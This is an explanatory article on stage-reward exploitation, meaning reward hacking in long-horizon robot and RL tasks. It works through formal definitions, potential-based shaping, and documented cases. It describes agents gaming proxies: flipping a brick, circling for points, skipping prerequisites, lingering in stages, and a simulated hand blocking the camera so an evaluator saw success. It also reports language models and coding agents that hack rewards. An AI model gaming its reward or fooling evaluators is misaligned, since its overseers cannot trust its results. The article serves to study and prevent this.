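# Stage-reward exploitation: policies that pass every stage and are still unsafe over the whole task

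## What stage rewards are and what they leave unchecked

Stage-reward exploitation is a machine learning failure in which an agent, trained on a long task with a reward for each stage, gets better at collecting those rewards while getting worse at the task. It is a kind of reward hacking, which means raising the training reward while doing worse on what the designer wanted. For example, a robot trained to fold laundry or pack a box can pass every stage and still leave something broken. Language models that reason step by step or use software tools can also be trained with rewards for intermediate steps.

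Designers have a good reason to pay by the stage, which is that long tasks are very hard to learn any other way.

### Why long tasks need rewards along the way

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the world is in some state (for a robot, the position of its joints and of the objects around it). The agent takes an action, the state changes, and a reward may follow. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, these days usually a trained neural network. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, or rollout. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

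G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1, and over a long episode small differences in it greatly change how much late rewards count. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.995 and cuts episodes off at 1,000 steps in a simulated test where a robot arm lifts a cube. A reward of 1 on the very last step is then worth about 0.007 at the start, compared with about 0.61 if γ were 0.9995.

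Discounting is the smaller part of the problem when the only reward is for finishing the task. A robot that packs most of a box and then drops the lid gets the same zero as a robot that never moves. A successful attempt earns one reward for the whole episode, so training needs many more attempts to distinguish useful moves from wasted ones. Later stages also get little practice, because the robot has to complete the earlier ones first. If each stage of a four-stage task succeeds 70% of the time, only about a third of attempts (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) reach stage four.

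A stage reward is given for completing a stage, or for estimated progress within it, so a policy can still learn from a failed attempt. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on a two-armed robot that packs a phone. The task has four stages and takes roughly 700 control steps, or 70 seconds. The robot drags the base of the box into position, puts the phone in, turns the lid and hands it to the right gripper, and closes the box. The paper starts with a supervised policy, trained on human demonstrations, and improves it by reinforcement learning inside a world model, a network that generates video predicting what the robot's cameras would show after each action. In 20 trials per policy on the real robot, the supervised policy packed the phone 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 50% with one reward for the whole trajectory and to 55% with stage rewards.

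The last two figures are 10 and 11 successes out of 20, so on their own they show almost nothing about stage rewards. The more detailed measurements are more informative. The training method compares eight attempts from the same starting point and shifts the policy toward those that beat the group's average. If all eight earn the same return, the policy learns nothing from them. About 51% of the groups gave a usable signal with a single end reward, compared with about 94% with stage rewards. On the real robot, the number of trials that got past placing the phone rose from 11 to 18, and the number that reached the final stage rose from 11 to 16.

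But 5 of those 16 then failed at closing the lid, compared with 1 of the earlier 11, so stage rewards had improved the middle of the task more than its end. Zhou and colleagues got their best reported result, 75%, only after they also started the imagined attempts equally often from the beginning of each stage, so that the policy practiced closing the lid as much as every other stage.

### How a learned reward model scores a stage

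In a simulator, a program can look up whether the lid is on, but on a real robot it has to infer this from camera images. Researchers often train a second network, called a reward model, to do this. SARM (stage-aware reward modeling) is a good example because each of its steps is simple.

It begins with labels. Annotators watch recordings of people steering the robot through a task such as folding a T-shirt, and mark where each subtask starts and ends. Chen and colleagues then average the share of time that each subtask takes. In their larger annotated set, grabbing the shirt took 5%, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it in the corner 10%. These shares become a progress scale from 0 to 1. The label of a video frame is

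y = P + ατ

where P is the combined share of the subtasks already finished, α is the share of the current one, and τ is the fraction of the current one that has gone by. A frame halfway through folding gets 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625, whether the flattening before it took ten seconds or a minute. Labels based on elapsed time alone could give the same flattened shirt anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

Two networks learn to reproduce these labels. One assigns a probability to each stage and selects the most probable. The other takes that stage as an input and estimates the progress within it. The formula combines both estimates into a single progress score. The input consists of the first frame of the episode, eight frames covering roughly the most recent eight seconds, and the positions of the robot's joints. Demonstrations mostly show progress being made, so Chen and colleagues also append short reversed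 clips to the training sequences to teach the model that progress can be lost. Without these clips, the model rated failed attempts too highly.

SARM is used mainly for imitation learning, and for reinforcement learning only in the small cube test. The 200 hours of T-shirt demonstrations were of mixed quality, and the method weights each stretch of 25 actions by the change in its progress score. A gain above 0.01 gets full weight, a smaller gain gets partial weight, and a loss gets none. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. Plain imitation of the same data succeeded in 1 and 0 trials, respectively. The same weighting with an older reward model, ReWiND, succeeded in 6 and 3, so much of the improvement depends on accurate scores.

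A year later, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to many tasks at once. Its stages are 21 action primitives that recur across tasks, such as picking, placing, folding and pouring, plus an extra class for moments when the model's confidence is low. The second network predicts how much of the episode remains, from −1 at the start to 0 at completion. Here the scores do drive reinforcement learning. In a loop named SPIRAL, the robot attempts the task, SARM2 scores every step, an update corrects the policy, and the robot tries again. People label one early batch of attempts and after that mainly reset the scene. The table gives successes over trials for folding shorts and for wiping a whiteboard.

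| Policy | Shorts, laid flat | Shorts, crumpled | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Start of the loop (already trained on demonstrations with SARM2 rewards) | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| After three rounds with an end-only reward | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| After three rounds with SARM2 rewards | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

In the end-only row, three rounds of extra practice left the robot slightly worse at crumpled shorts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the flattening stage, which lasts about three minutes, too long for one signal at the end to separate good moves from bad ones. Two successes against four is weak evidence, but it fits what the phone-packing groups showed. SPIRAL also rewards the outcome of the whole episode, so stage rewards alone don't account for the result in the bottom row.

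These are real improvements in getting tasks done. A trial counted as a success if the robot produced the right end result within a time limit, so the results are little evidence of how it got there.

### The closed drawer

Suppose a robot must open a drawer, put an object in it and close it. The designer gives a reward at each of three stages, when the drawer is open, when the object is inside and when the drawer is closed. These rewards are a proxy, or stand-in, for the true objective, which is an object stored in a closed drawer with nothing damaged on the way.

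A closed drawer looks the same from the outside whether or not the object is in it. The drawer starts out closed and empty, so a check that tests only whether it is closed would pass at step zero, before the robot has done anything. Closing the drawer should count only if the object is already inside, which makes that condition a prerequisite of the last stage. Verifying it requires either a view into the drawer or a record of what happened earlier. A camera over the table helps if the object is still lying there, but not if it has rolled onto the floor, out of view.

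Existing reward models come fairly close to this situation. The stage classifiers in WoVR+ see only the current camera images, not earlier ones, and the last stage counts as complete when the lid is aligned and the box fully closed. A closed box with no phone in it would seem to meet that description. This doesn't affect the success rates Zhou and colleagues report, because they count a stage only in trials that completed the previous one. But they do not test how the classifier would reward a policy that closed the box without completing the earlier stages.

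SARM's input includes earlier frames, but only the first one and those from about the last eight seconds, while people took one to three minutes to fold a crumpled shirt. If the robot dropped the object twenty seconds before shutting the drawer, the drop would fall outside that window. The training data is a second reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues discarded every annotated demonstration that lacked a subtask, as well as those with serious mistakes. This is sensible for getting clean labels, but it means the model had no annotated example of a skipped stage. Reversed clips, which show work being undone, are not quite a substitute.

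One of their robot trials resembles the case of the closed, empty drawer. The robot flattened a shirt, almost finished folding it, crumpled it again, and then placed the unfolded shirt in the corner where a folded one belongs. ReWiND gave this "fake finish" a high progress score. SARM's score tracked the failure correctly, so a better model can avoid this error, at least when the shirt is in view of the camera, whereas a closed drawer hides its contents. The trial is also not a case of exploitation, because the robot simply failed at the task, and nothing indicates that training had taught it to fake the ending.

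### The concern in the survey literature

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, argues that stage rewards might teach a policy to pass every stage and still be unsafe over the whole task. Besides physical safety, the survey covers what it calls procedural safety, which means that throughout an attempt the robot keeps to the task's order, preconditions and constraints and stays in states from which it can recover.

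In Section 4.4.2 of the survey, Kim and colleagues first make the case for stage-aware objectives, citing SARM as an example. They argue that a single overall reward tends to blur the difference between meeting the prerequisites and finishing the task, so procedural errors can build up unnoticed. Splitting the task into stages lets training penalise those errors more directly. But they caution that the policy's estimate of progress, its memory and its stage rewards may not match the task's true dependencies, and that training may only make behaviour more coherent locally or more successful in situations like those in the training data. In that case, a policy can look orderly and still skip hidden prerequisites, build up risk that it cannot undo, or exploit its stage rewards at the expense of safety over the whole task.

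The last item on that list is broad, since a policy that skips a prerequisite to earn a reward is exploiting a stage reward too. What the other two leave over is collecting reward without advancing. That gives three forms of failure, and the drawer has room for all of them:

- **Collecting reward without advancing.** If every opening of the drawer pays, the robot can open and shut it all day and never touch the object.
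- **Skipping prerequisites.** The robot shuts the drawer with nothing in it, and the check on the last stage passes.
- **Accumulating unrecoverable risk.** The robot pulls a heavy drawer further and further out. Every extra centimetre still counts as "open", until the cabinet starts to tip and no movement of the arm can stop it. The cabinet is then in an unrecoverable state, one from which no available policy can get back to safety with acceptable probability.

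Kim and colleagues present this as an open gap in current methods, which don't rule out these failures. The passage cites no experiment in which a robot trained on stage rewards did any of these things, and it gives no estimate of how often they happen. Under the survey's grading of evidence, support for stage-aware objectives is empirical and tied to the conditions of training, with no mathematical bound on how often a policy will break procedure.

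## When a policy counts as exploiting a stage reward

Kim and colleagues describe what exploitation would look like, but deciding whether a particular policy is exploiting a stage reward requires a more exact rule. Some arithmetic on the drawer task gives a clear first case.

Say that opening the drawer, placing the object and closing the drawer pay 1 each, at most once per attempt, and ignore discounting. The check on the last stage tests only whether the robot has shut a drawer that it opened. The robot never fails at opening or closing, but it fumbles the object 60% of the time, and a fumble ends the attempt. A robot that tries to do the whole task collects 1 for opening and, 40% of the time, 2 more:

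1 + 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 1.8

A robot that opens the drawer and shuts it again without touching the object earns a return of 2 every time. It never succeeds, while a robot that attempts the whole task succeeds 40% of the time. Training that maximises the return still favours the first robot's policy.

The shortcut can yield more reward because it avoids a risky step that the robot would otherwise have to complete to get the last reward. If placing works with probability p, the expected return without the shortcut is 1 + 2p, so the shortcut yields more whenever p is below one half. A robot that places the object successfully 70% of the time has an expected return of 2.4 without the shortcut and would lose reward by switching to it.

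### The definition and its theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of reversal into a formal definition. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies in some environment. The two rewards are hackable over that set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under R₁ and R₂. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. In the drawer task, let R₁ be the stage rewards and let R₂ pay 1 for an object in a closed drawer. Switching from the honest policy to the empty drawer takes J₁ from 1.8 up to 2 and J₂ from 0.4 down to 0, so the stage rewards are hackable.

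Their main theorem is that if the set contains all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing about how the environment responds to actions.

The drawer example shows why randomness in a policy matters. At p = 0.7, the honest robot gets 2.4 in stage reward and 0.7 on the true objective, the empty-drawer robot gets 2 and 0, and a robot that does nothing gets 0 and 0. There is no reversal among these three, but adding a randomized robot creates one. This robot tosses a coin at the start, does the task honestly on heads and does nothing on tails, so it gets 1.2 and 0.35. The empty-drawer robot gets more stage reward than this robot but scores lower on the true objective.

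The same argument works in general. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst one, and choosing between these with a weighted coin can give any expected return in between. If some third policy matches one mixture under R₁ and a different mixture under R₂, then the two rewards disagree about whether it is better than a mixture halfway between them. Unhackable rewards never disagree in this way, so every policy must match the same mixture under both, which means the rewards rank all policies identically. This proof covers policies that toss a coin once at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that randomise separately in each state, using the linearity of expected return in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

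Only some restrictions on the set of policies can help. The theorem still holds if we keep only the policies that score close to the best, or only those that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets, because for any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy is unhackable. Without coins, the drawer robot has just five policies: do nothing, open and stop, open and close, open and place, or do all three stages. At p = 0.7 their stage returns are 0, 1, 2, 1.7 and 2.4. The last policy has the highest return and is the only one that ever stores the object, so the stage rewards are unhackable over these five. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set to two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward.

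The coin-tossing robot makes the rewards hackable at p = 0.7, but a robot that already does the task honestly gains nothing by switching to the empty drawer. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Still, the theorem means that we can't rule out hacking from the reward function alone, without knowing which policies training will pass through.

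*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as one trained on human demonstrations. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and a policy optimised for the proxy counts as reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. If the honest drawer robot is the base policy, the stage rewards meet the correlation requirement because the step that stores the object also earns a stage reward. A policy that leaves the drawer empty lowers success from 40% to zero, so it counts as hacking. A policy that raised success only to 45% when 90% was possible would not count, because it would still do better than the base policy.

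### Hard cases

Popov and colleagues ran into a real example while designing stage rewards for a simulated robot arm. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), the arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The composite reward gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. A brick counted as grasped whenever it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that it could only get there if the arm was holding it. One agent flipped the brick over instead, because the reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.

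*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the underside, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Its wording suggests that the reward grows with height, but a reply in the comments on the forum copy corrects this. The bonus was fixed once the underside passed 3 cm, so flipping the brick earned all of it.

Most people would call flipping the brick exploitation, but the formal definitions require a comparison with another policy. If the robot had never stacked a brick before, its true return was already zero and flipping doesn't lower it, so the definitions don't count it as exploitation. They do if the comparison is with a policy that usually drops the brick, sometimes stacks it, and earns less stage reward overall. For a robot that starts from nothing, a sensible comparison is what the same training could have achieved with a correct check.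 Popov and colleagues' learned policies later stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts, so a much better policy was possible.

Incompetence is easier to distinguish from exploitation. A robot that fumbles most objects does badly on both the stage rewards and the true objective. If more training makes it clumsier, both returns fall, whereas exploitation requires the stage return to rise.

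A policy that completes the stages in a valid but unusual order is harder to classify. Suppose a robot picks up the object first, hooks the drawer open with its elbow, drops the object in and pushes the drawer shut. If this works half the time, and the check on opening gives a reward only when the gripper is on the handle, the robot's expected stage reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The ordinary robot's is 1.8, even though it stores the object less often (40% against 50%). This is a reversal under Skalse and colleagues' symmetric definition, but the elbow robot isn't exploiting anything. The danger is that training would replace its method with a worse one that gets more stage reward.

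Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped brick to Move 37, a move that surprised human experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in a match it won. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. For stage rewards, the best available test is whether the unusual order does worse on the true objective. That objective includes the order itself only where the task depends on it.

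A policy can exploit a stage reward even if its unsafe step usually does no harm. Suppose the robot yanks the drawer open to save time, which raises its success rate to 60% but tips the cabinet over in another 5% of attempts. Its stage return rises from 1.8 to 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2. If the true objective subtracts 10 for a toppled cabinet, its true return falls from 0.4 to 0.6 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.1. This counts as exploitation even in the attempts that end well, because the definition compares expected returns, not single outcomes. Testing could easily miss the problem, since 20 trials have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing without a toppled cabinet. Whether the policy is exploiting the stage reward also depends on the size of the penalty, because with a penalty below 4, yanking the drawer would raise the true return.

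### Two similar failures

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained with a correct reward learns the wrong goal and pursues it competently in a new situation. DeepMind (2022) gives the example of an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert agent visits them in that order, and the learner finds that following the expert earns reward. The reward is correct, but a learner that only follows would visit the spheres in the wrong order if its guide did.

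Stage-reward exploitation differs from learning the wrong goal in that the reward function rewards the failure. If a robot shuts an empty drawer in a new kitchen and the stage check would correctly give no reward, the robot has learned the wrong goal. If the check would reward it, the reward function is wrong. The two problems need different repairs, because a better check does little for a robot that was already trained with a good one.

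Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example with a sensor or the memory where the reward is stored. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, while Krakovna and colleagues list it as a separate challenge. A robot that shuts an empty drawer leaves the check unchanged, whereas a robot that paints over the camera changes it. Some cases are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that a human evaluator thought it had succeeded. The hand didn't alter the camera, but it controlled what the camera could see. Tightening the check for a stage reward can stop a robot from exploiting it, but doesn't help if the robot can alter the check.

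### Whether more capable agents exploit more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments (traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid). Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and some measured it in only part of the environment. None of the nine was a set of stage rewards. For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained policies whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude, and scored them on the true reward.

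Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at some model size. The clearest case is a highway ramp, where the proxy for a short average commute was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway could go faster, but the stopped cars never reached their destinations. In most of the cases tested, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even in policies that exploited the proxy.

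Four proxies did no such harm. In one Riverraid test, larger networks played better by both measures. One of the five failures depends on which objective is treated as the true reward. In the glucose task, the larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the patient's costs as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same environment with health as the true reward and a proxy that emphasised insulin cost.

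The retest covers three of the four environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and closer to zero is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The penalty in the third row discourages the policy from visiting state-action pairs that are rare under the base policy, and its figures are for the best of several penalty strengths.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
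|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with a penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

So the failures were real and large, and staying close to familiar behaviour prevented them. But this retest did not vary model size, and later results on size and capability are mixed.

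Some results resemble Pan and colleagues' pattern. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward at a rate of 0.08, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for models of 7 to 8 billion. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, found the opposite trend. Nearly all models did well on the public tests, and stronger models' scores dropped less on held-out tests, though no model eliminated the drop. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. There were only 9 ambiguous problems, so that difference is weak evidence. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger models hacked less, but its lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model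 with an improved reward and clean data, was still 11.9%.

The drawer example suggests how these results could fit together. A more capable agent is better both at finding shortcuts and at doing the task. When the intended behaviour can earn 3 and the shortcut only 2, a robot that gets good enough at placing objects should stop using the shortcut. In the highway example, however, blocking the ramp earns more proxy reward than good driving, so a better optimiser only learns to block it sooner. A designer who expects capability to solve the problem should therefore check whether the policy with the highest reward is one they would want.

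### Whether every added reward is one more thing to exploit

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, that each extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. If they are right, stage rewards should be easier to exploit than sparse ones, because they consist of extra components. The flipped brick supports the argument, since without a reward for grasping, the policy would have had no bonus to collect by flipping the brick.

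But an added reward can also remove an exploit. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If only cleaning the attic is rewarded, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable. If cleaning the bedroom is rewarded equally, the reward becomes unhackable over the robot's deterministic policies, because a policy with a higher score never cleans fewer rooms. Their other example shows that equal rewards for unequal stages can be hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but each earns a reward of 1, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen, even though the first two rooms are worth 2.5 together and the kitchen is worth 3.

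The same is true of the drawer task. With no reward for placing the object, a robot that tries to place it expects 1.4, while one that closes the drawer empty gets 2. Adding a reward of 1 for placing narrows the gap to 1.8 against 2, and a reward of 2 reverses it, to 2.2 against 2. Rewarding closing only when the object is inside would also fix this. Replacing all the rewards with a single reward for a closed drawer makes things worse, because the robot that leaves the drawer empty then gets 1 every time and the one that tries to place the object expects 0.4. The risk therefore depends less on the number of rewards than on whether each check can pass without the work it stands for, and how much reward that brings compared with doing the work.

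One class of added rewards, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) recall from earlier work in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Yang and colleagues' claim is still a useful reason to test every new term, and sometimes a designer doesn't need to add any. Popov and colleagues' robot learned nothing from the stacking reward alone when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. When attempts began at random points along the path of an already trained controller, it learned to stack from that reward alone within a million steps in every training run.

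## Collecting stage rewards without advancing

In the drawer calculations so far, each stage gave a reward at most once per attempt. Without that rule, a robot can collect extra reward by looping, which means undoing a stage and completing it again. Lingering is even easier. If a good state gives reward at every step, the policy can reach that state and stay there.

### Three early cases

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each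 circle where it was heading towards the goal.

A lecture from Brown University (2024) describes a variant in which the extra reward is for balancing. The loop then becomes a case of lingering, because the agent collects reward for as long as it stays upright. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, circling can be its best policy.

The lecture's other example is a robot soccer player, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also cites. The player is rewarded for getting the ball because it can't score without it. It can touch the ball many times for every goal it might score, and the rewards for those touches can add up to more than the reward for the goal.

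The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the route and the score does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

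### What a loop or a pause earns

Suppose a reward model gives a shirt-folding robot a progress score between 0 and 1, as SARM does. A forward-only reward adds every rise in the score and ignores every fall. If the robot takes the shirt from 0.4 to 0.6, crumples it back to 0.4 and starts again, it gains 0.2 each time. It already received 0.4 for reaching 0.4, so three loops bring its total to 1, the same as for folding the whole shirt, and a fourth brings it to 1.2. If the reward also subtracts every fall, each loop adds 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

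SARM's own weighting also ignores lost progress. In imitation learning, the robot can't collect more weight by looping, because it learns from fixed recordings. But if the same rule were used as a reward in reinforcement learning, looping would earn the robot more reward.

Lingering becomes profitable when the reward is the score itself, paid at every step. With γ = 0.99, holding a score of 0.9 for 500 steps is worth

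0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 89.4

A robot that finishes at step 200, which ends the episode, earns at most

(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 86.6

if there is no bonus for finishing. Even this assumes a perfect score from the very first step. In a more realistic comparison, two robots both gain 0.005 per step, and one of them stops at 0.9 and waits there until step 500. The robot that finishes earns about 29.5 and the one that waits earns about 40.8. A finishing bonus would have to be about 85 to close this gap, because discounting cuts its value to 13% by step 200.

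Subtracting 1 from every score would penalize waiting, but it could also make dropping the object score higher than finishing the task. A robot that finished would total about −57. If dropping the object also ended the episode, a robot that dropped it at step 10 would total more than −10.

Rewarding changes in the score avoids both problems more cleanly. ViStep-RL improved when it rewarded incremental rather than cumulative progress, while RoboLongR acknowledges that its reward can favour lingering.

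### A robot that kept to the stage it had mastered

An experiment with legged robots suggests that lingering can also stop a policy from learning later stages. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots with one arm to walk to a box, grasp it, carry it to a target and release it. They divided the task into seven numbered stages and enforced their order, partly because agents without this structure tended to take shortcuts such as kicking the box to the target.

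Their method changes the stage rewards during training. After each episode, it multiplies the reward weights for the stage where the robot ended up by a constant, up to a cap, and divides the weights for all other stages by the same constant, down to a floor. The robot therefore gets the strongest signal for the stage where it is stuck.

To test this, An and colleagues used a simpler task in which the gripper had to reach four points in sequence. They compared their method with two fixed rules for what happens to a stage's rewards once the robot has completed it:

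- **Completed stages pay the maximum.** The robot got stuck at the third stage for about 3,000 training iterations. An and colleagues attribute this to the large rewards from earlier stages, which made the small initial rewards for the fourth stage hard to detect.
- **Completed stages pay the minimum.** The robot never got past the first stage. In their explanation, the policy preferred to exploit rewards it had already mastered over moving to a stage with no immediate return.

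The second result is consistent with the robot lingering in a stage to keep collecting its reward. Completing the stage reduces that reward, and the next stage gives little until the robot has learned how to do it. An and colleagues infer this explanation from the training curves, but a robot that had never found the second point would produce a similar curve. The comparison still points to the rewards as a cause, because the robot got much further on the same task under the other rule.

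An and colleagues report a related problem when two robots carried a box together. After bringing the box to the target, the robots had to learn to lower it, which conflicts with the lifting they had just learned. Reaching the target therefore brought no immediate further reward, and between about 2,800 and 3,800 iterations, more episodes ended one stage short of it. They suggest that the optimiser may avoid the target and keep exploiting the rewards for approaching it. Their method then raised the rewards for the approach until the policy moved past the bottleneck.

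In 500 simulated trials of the full task with one robot, their method succeeded 93.6% of the time. A policy trained with the earlier method on which they based the two fixed rules never succeeded. But their method has to adjust its weights throughout training and doesn't guarantee that the final policy is the best one for the task.

### Why potential-based shaping removes the profit

Ng and colleagues found a form of extra reward that does have such a guarantee. They start with any function Φ that gives each state a score, called a potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in that score:

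F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the original reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The first half of the result follows from adding up the extra reward over an episode. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the total is

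[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. That makes the two rewards unhackable under the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

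In the drawer task, let Φ be 1 when the drawer is open and 0 when it is shut. Opening it gives a reward of γ × 1 − 0 = γ. Shutting it on the next step gives γ × 0 − 1 = −1, which is −γ when discounted by one step, so the loop's total reward is zero. A robot that lingers at a score of 0.9 with γ = 0.99 receives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step.

The formula includes γ because later losses count for less. If the reward is the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a robot that loses 0.2 of progress ten steps after gaining it still gets 0.2 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.2 ≈ 0.02 from the loop, about a tenth of what it would get from the forward-only reward.

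### Where the cancellation can fail

Most robot episodes end, and the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) then matters because the policy can influence where and when they end. Suppose γ = 0.99, and the robot starts at Φ = 0 and earns a true reward of 1 for storing the object at step 200. Dropping the object out of reach also ends the episode. If the designer leaves Φ at 0.5 in that state, dropping the object at step 10 earns 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.45. Storing it, with Φ = 1 at the end, earns only 0.99²⁰⁰ × (1 + 1) ≈ 0.27.

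The solution is to set Φ to 0 in every terminal state, whether the episode ends in success or failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Dropping the object then earns 0 and storing it earns 0.13. A robot that finishes from a score of 0.9 gets −0.9 in extra reward on its last step. This removes the extra reward it collected on the way, which it would also lose if it failed.

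A time limit needs different treatment because it ends the episode in a nonterminal state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave Φ unchanged in that state. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the discounted potential left at the cutoff is at most 4% of the largest potential, so the guarantee holds almost exactly.

With stage rewards, a score may measure progress on the current stage only. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. They use the score as a potential and claim that it can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. If so, a designer wouldn't have to trust the language model's scores.

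But their formula, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old subgoal g in both terms even when the agent completes it and gets a new one. The next step subtracts the score for the new subgoal, so the two scores don't cancel. In the drawer task, leaving out discounting, the robot earns 1 for opening the drawer and receives the subgoal "put the object in", on which its score is 0. It shuts the drawer, and its score stays at 0. Their planner replans at intervals and after failures, so it may well issue "open the drawer" again, and the robot can then earn another 1.

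Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state example, and the best policy stayed the same even when the potentials were 10 to 20 times larger than the original reward. The scores in that example depend only on the state, so the check could not detect a problem with changing subgoals. Using the new subgoal in the first term would restore the cancellation. A single progress scale for the whole task, like SARM's, would also work and avoid a sudden drop in the score whenever the robot completes a subgoal.

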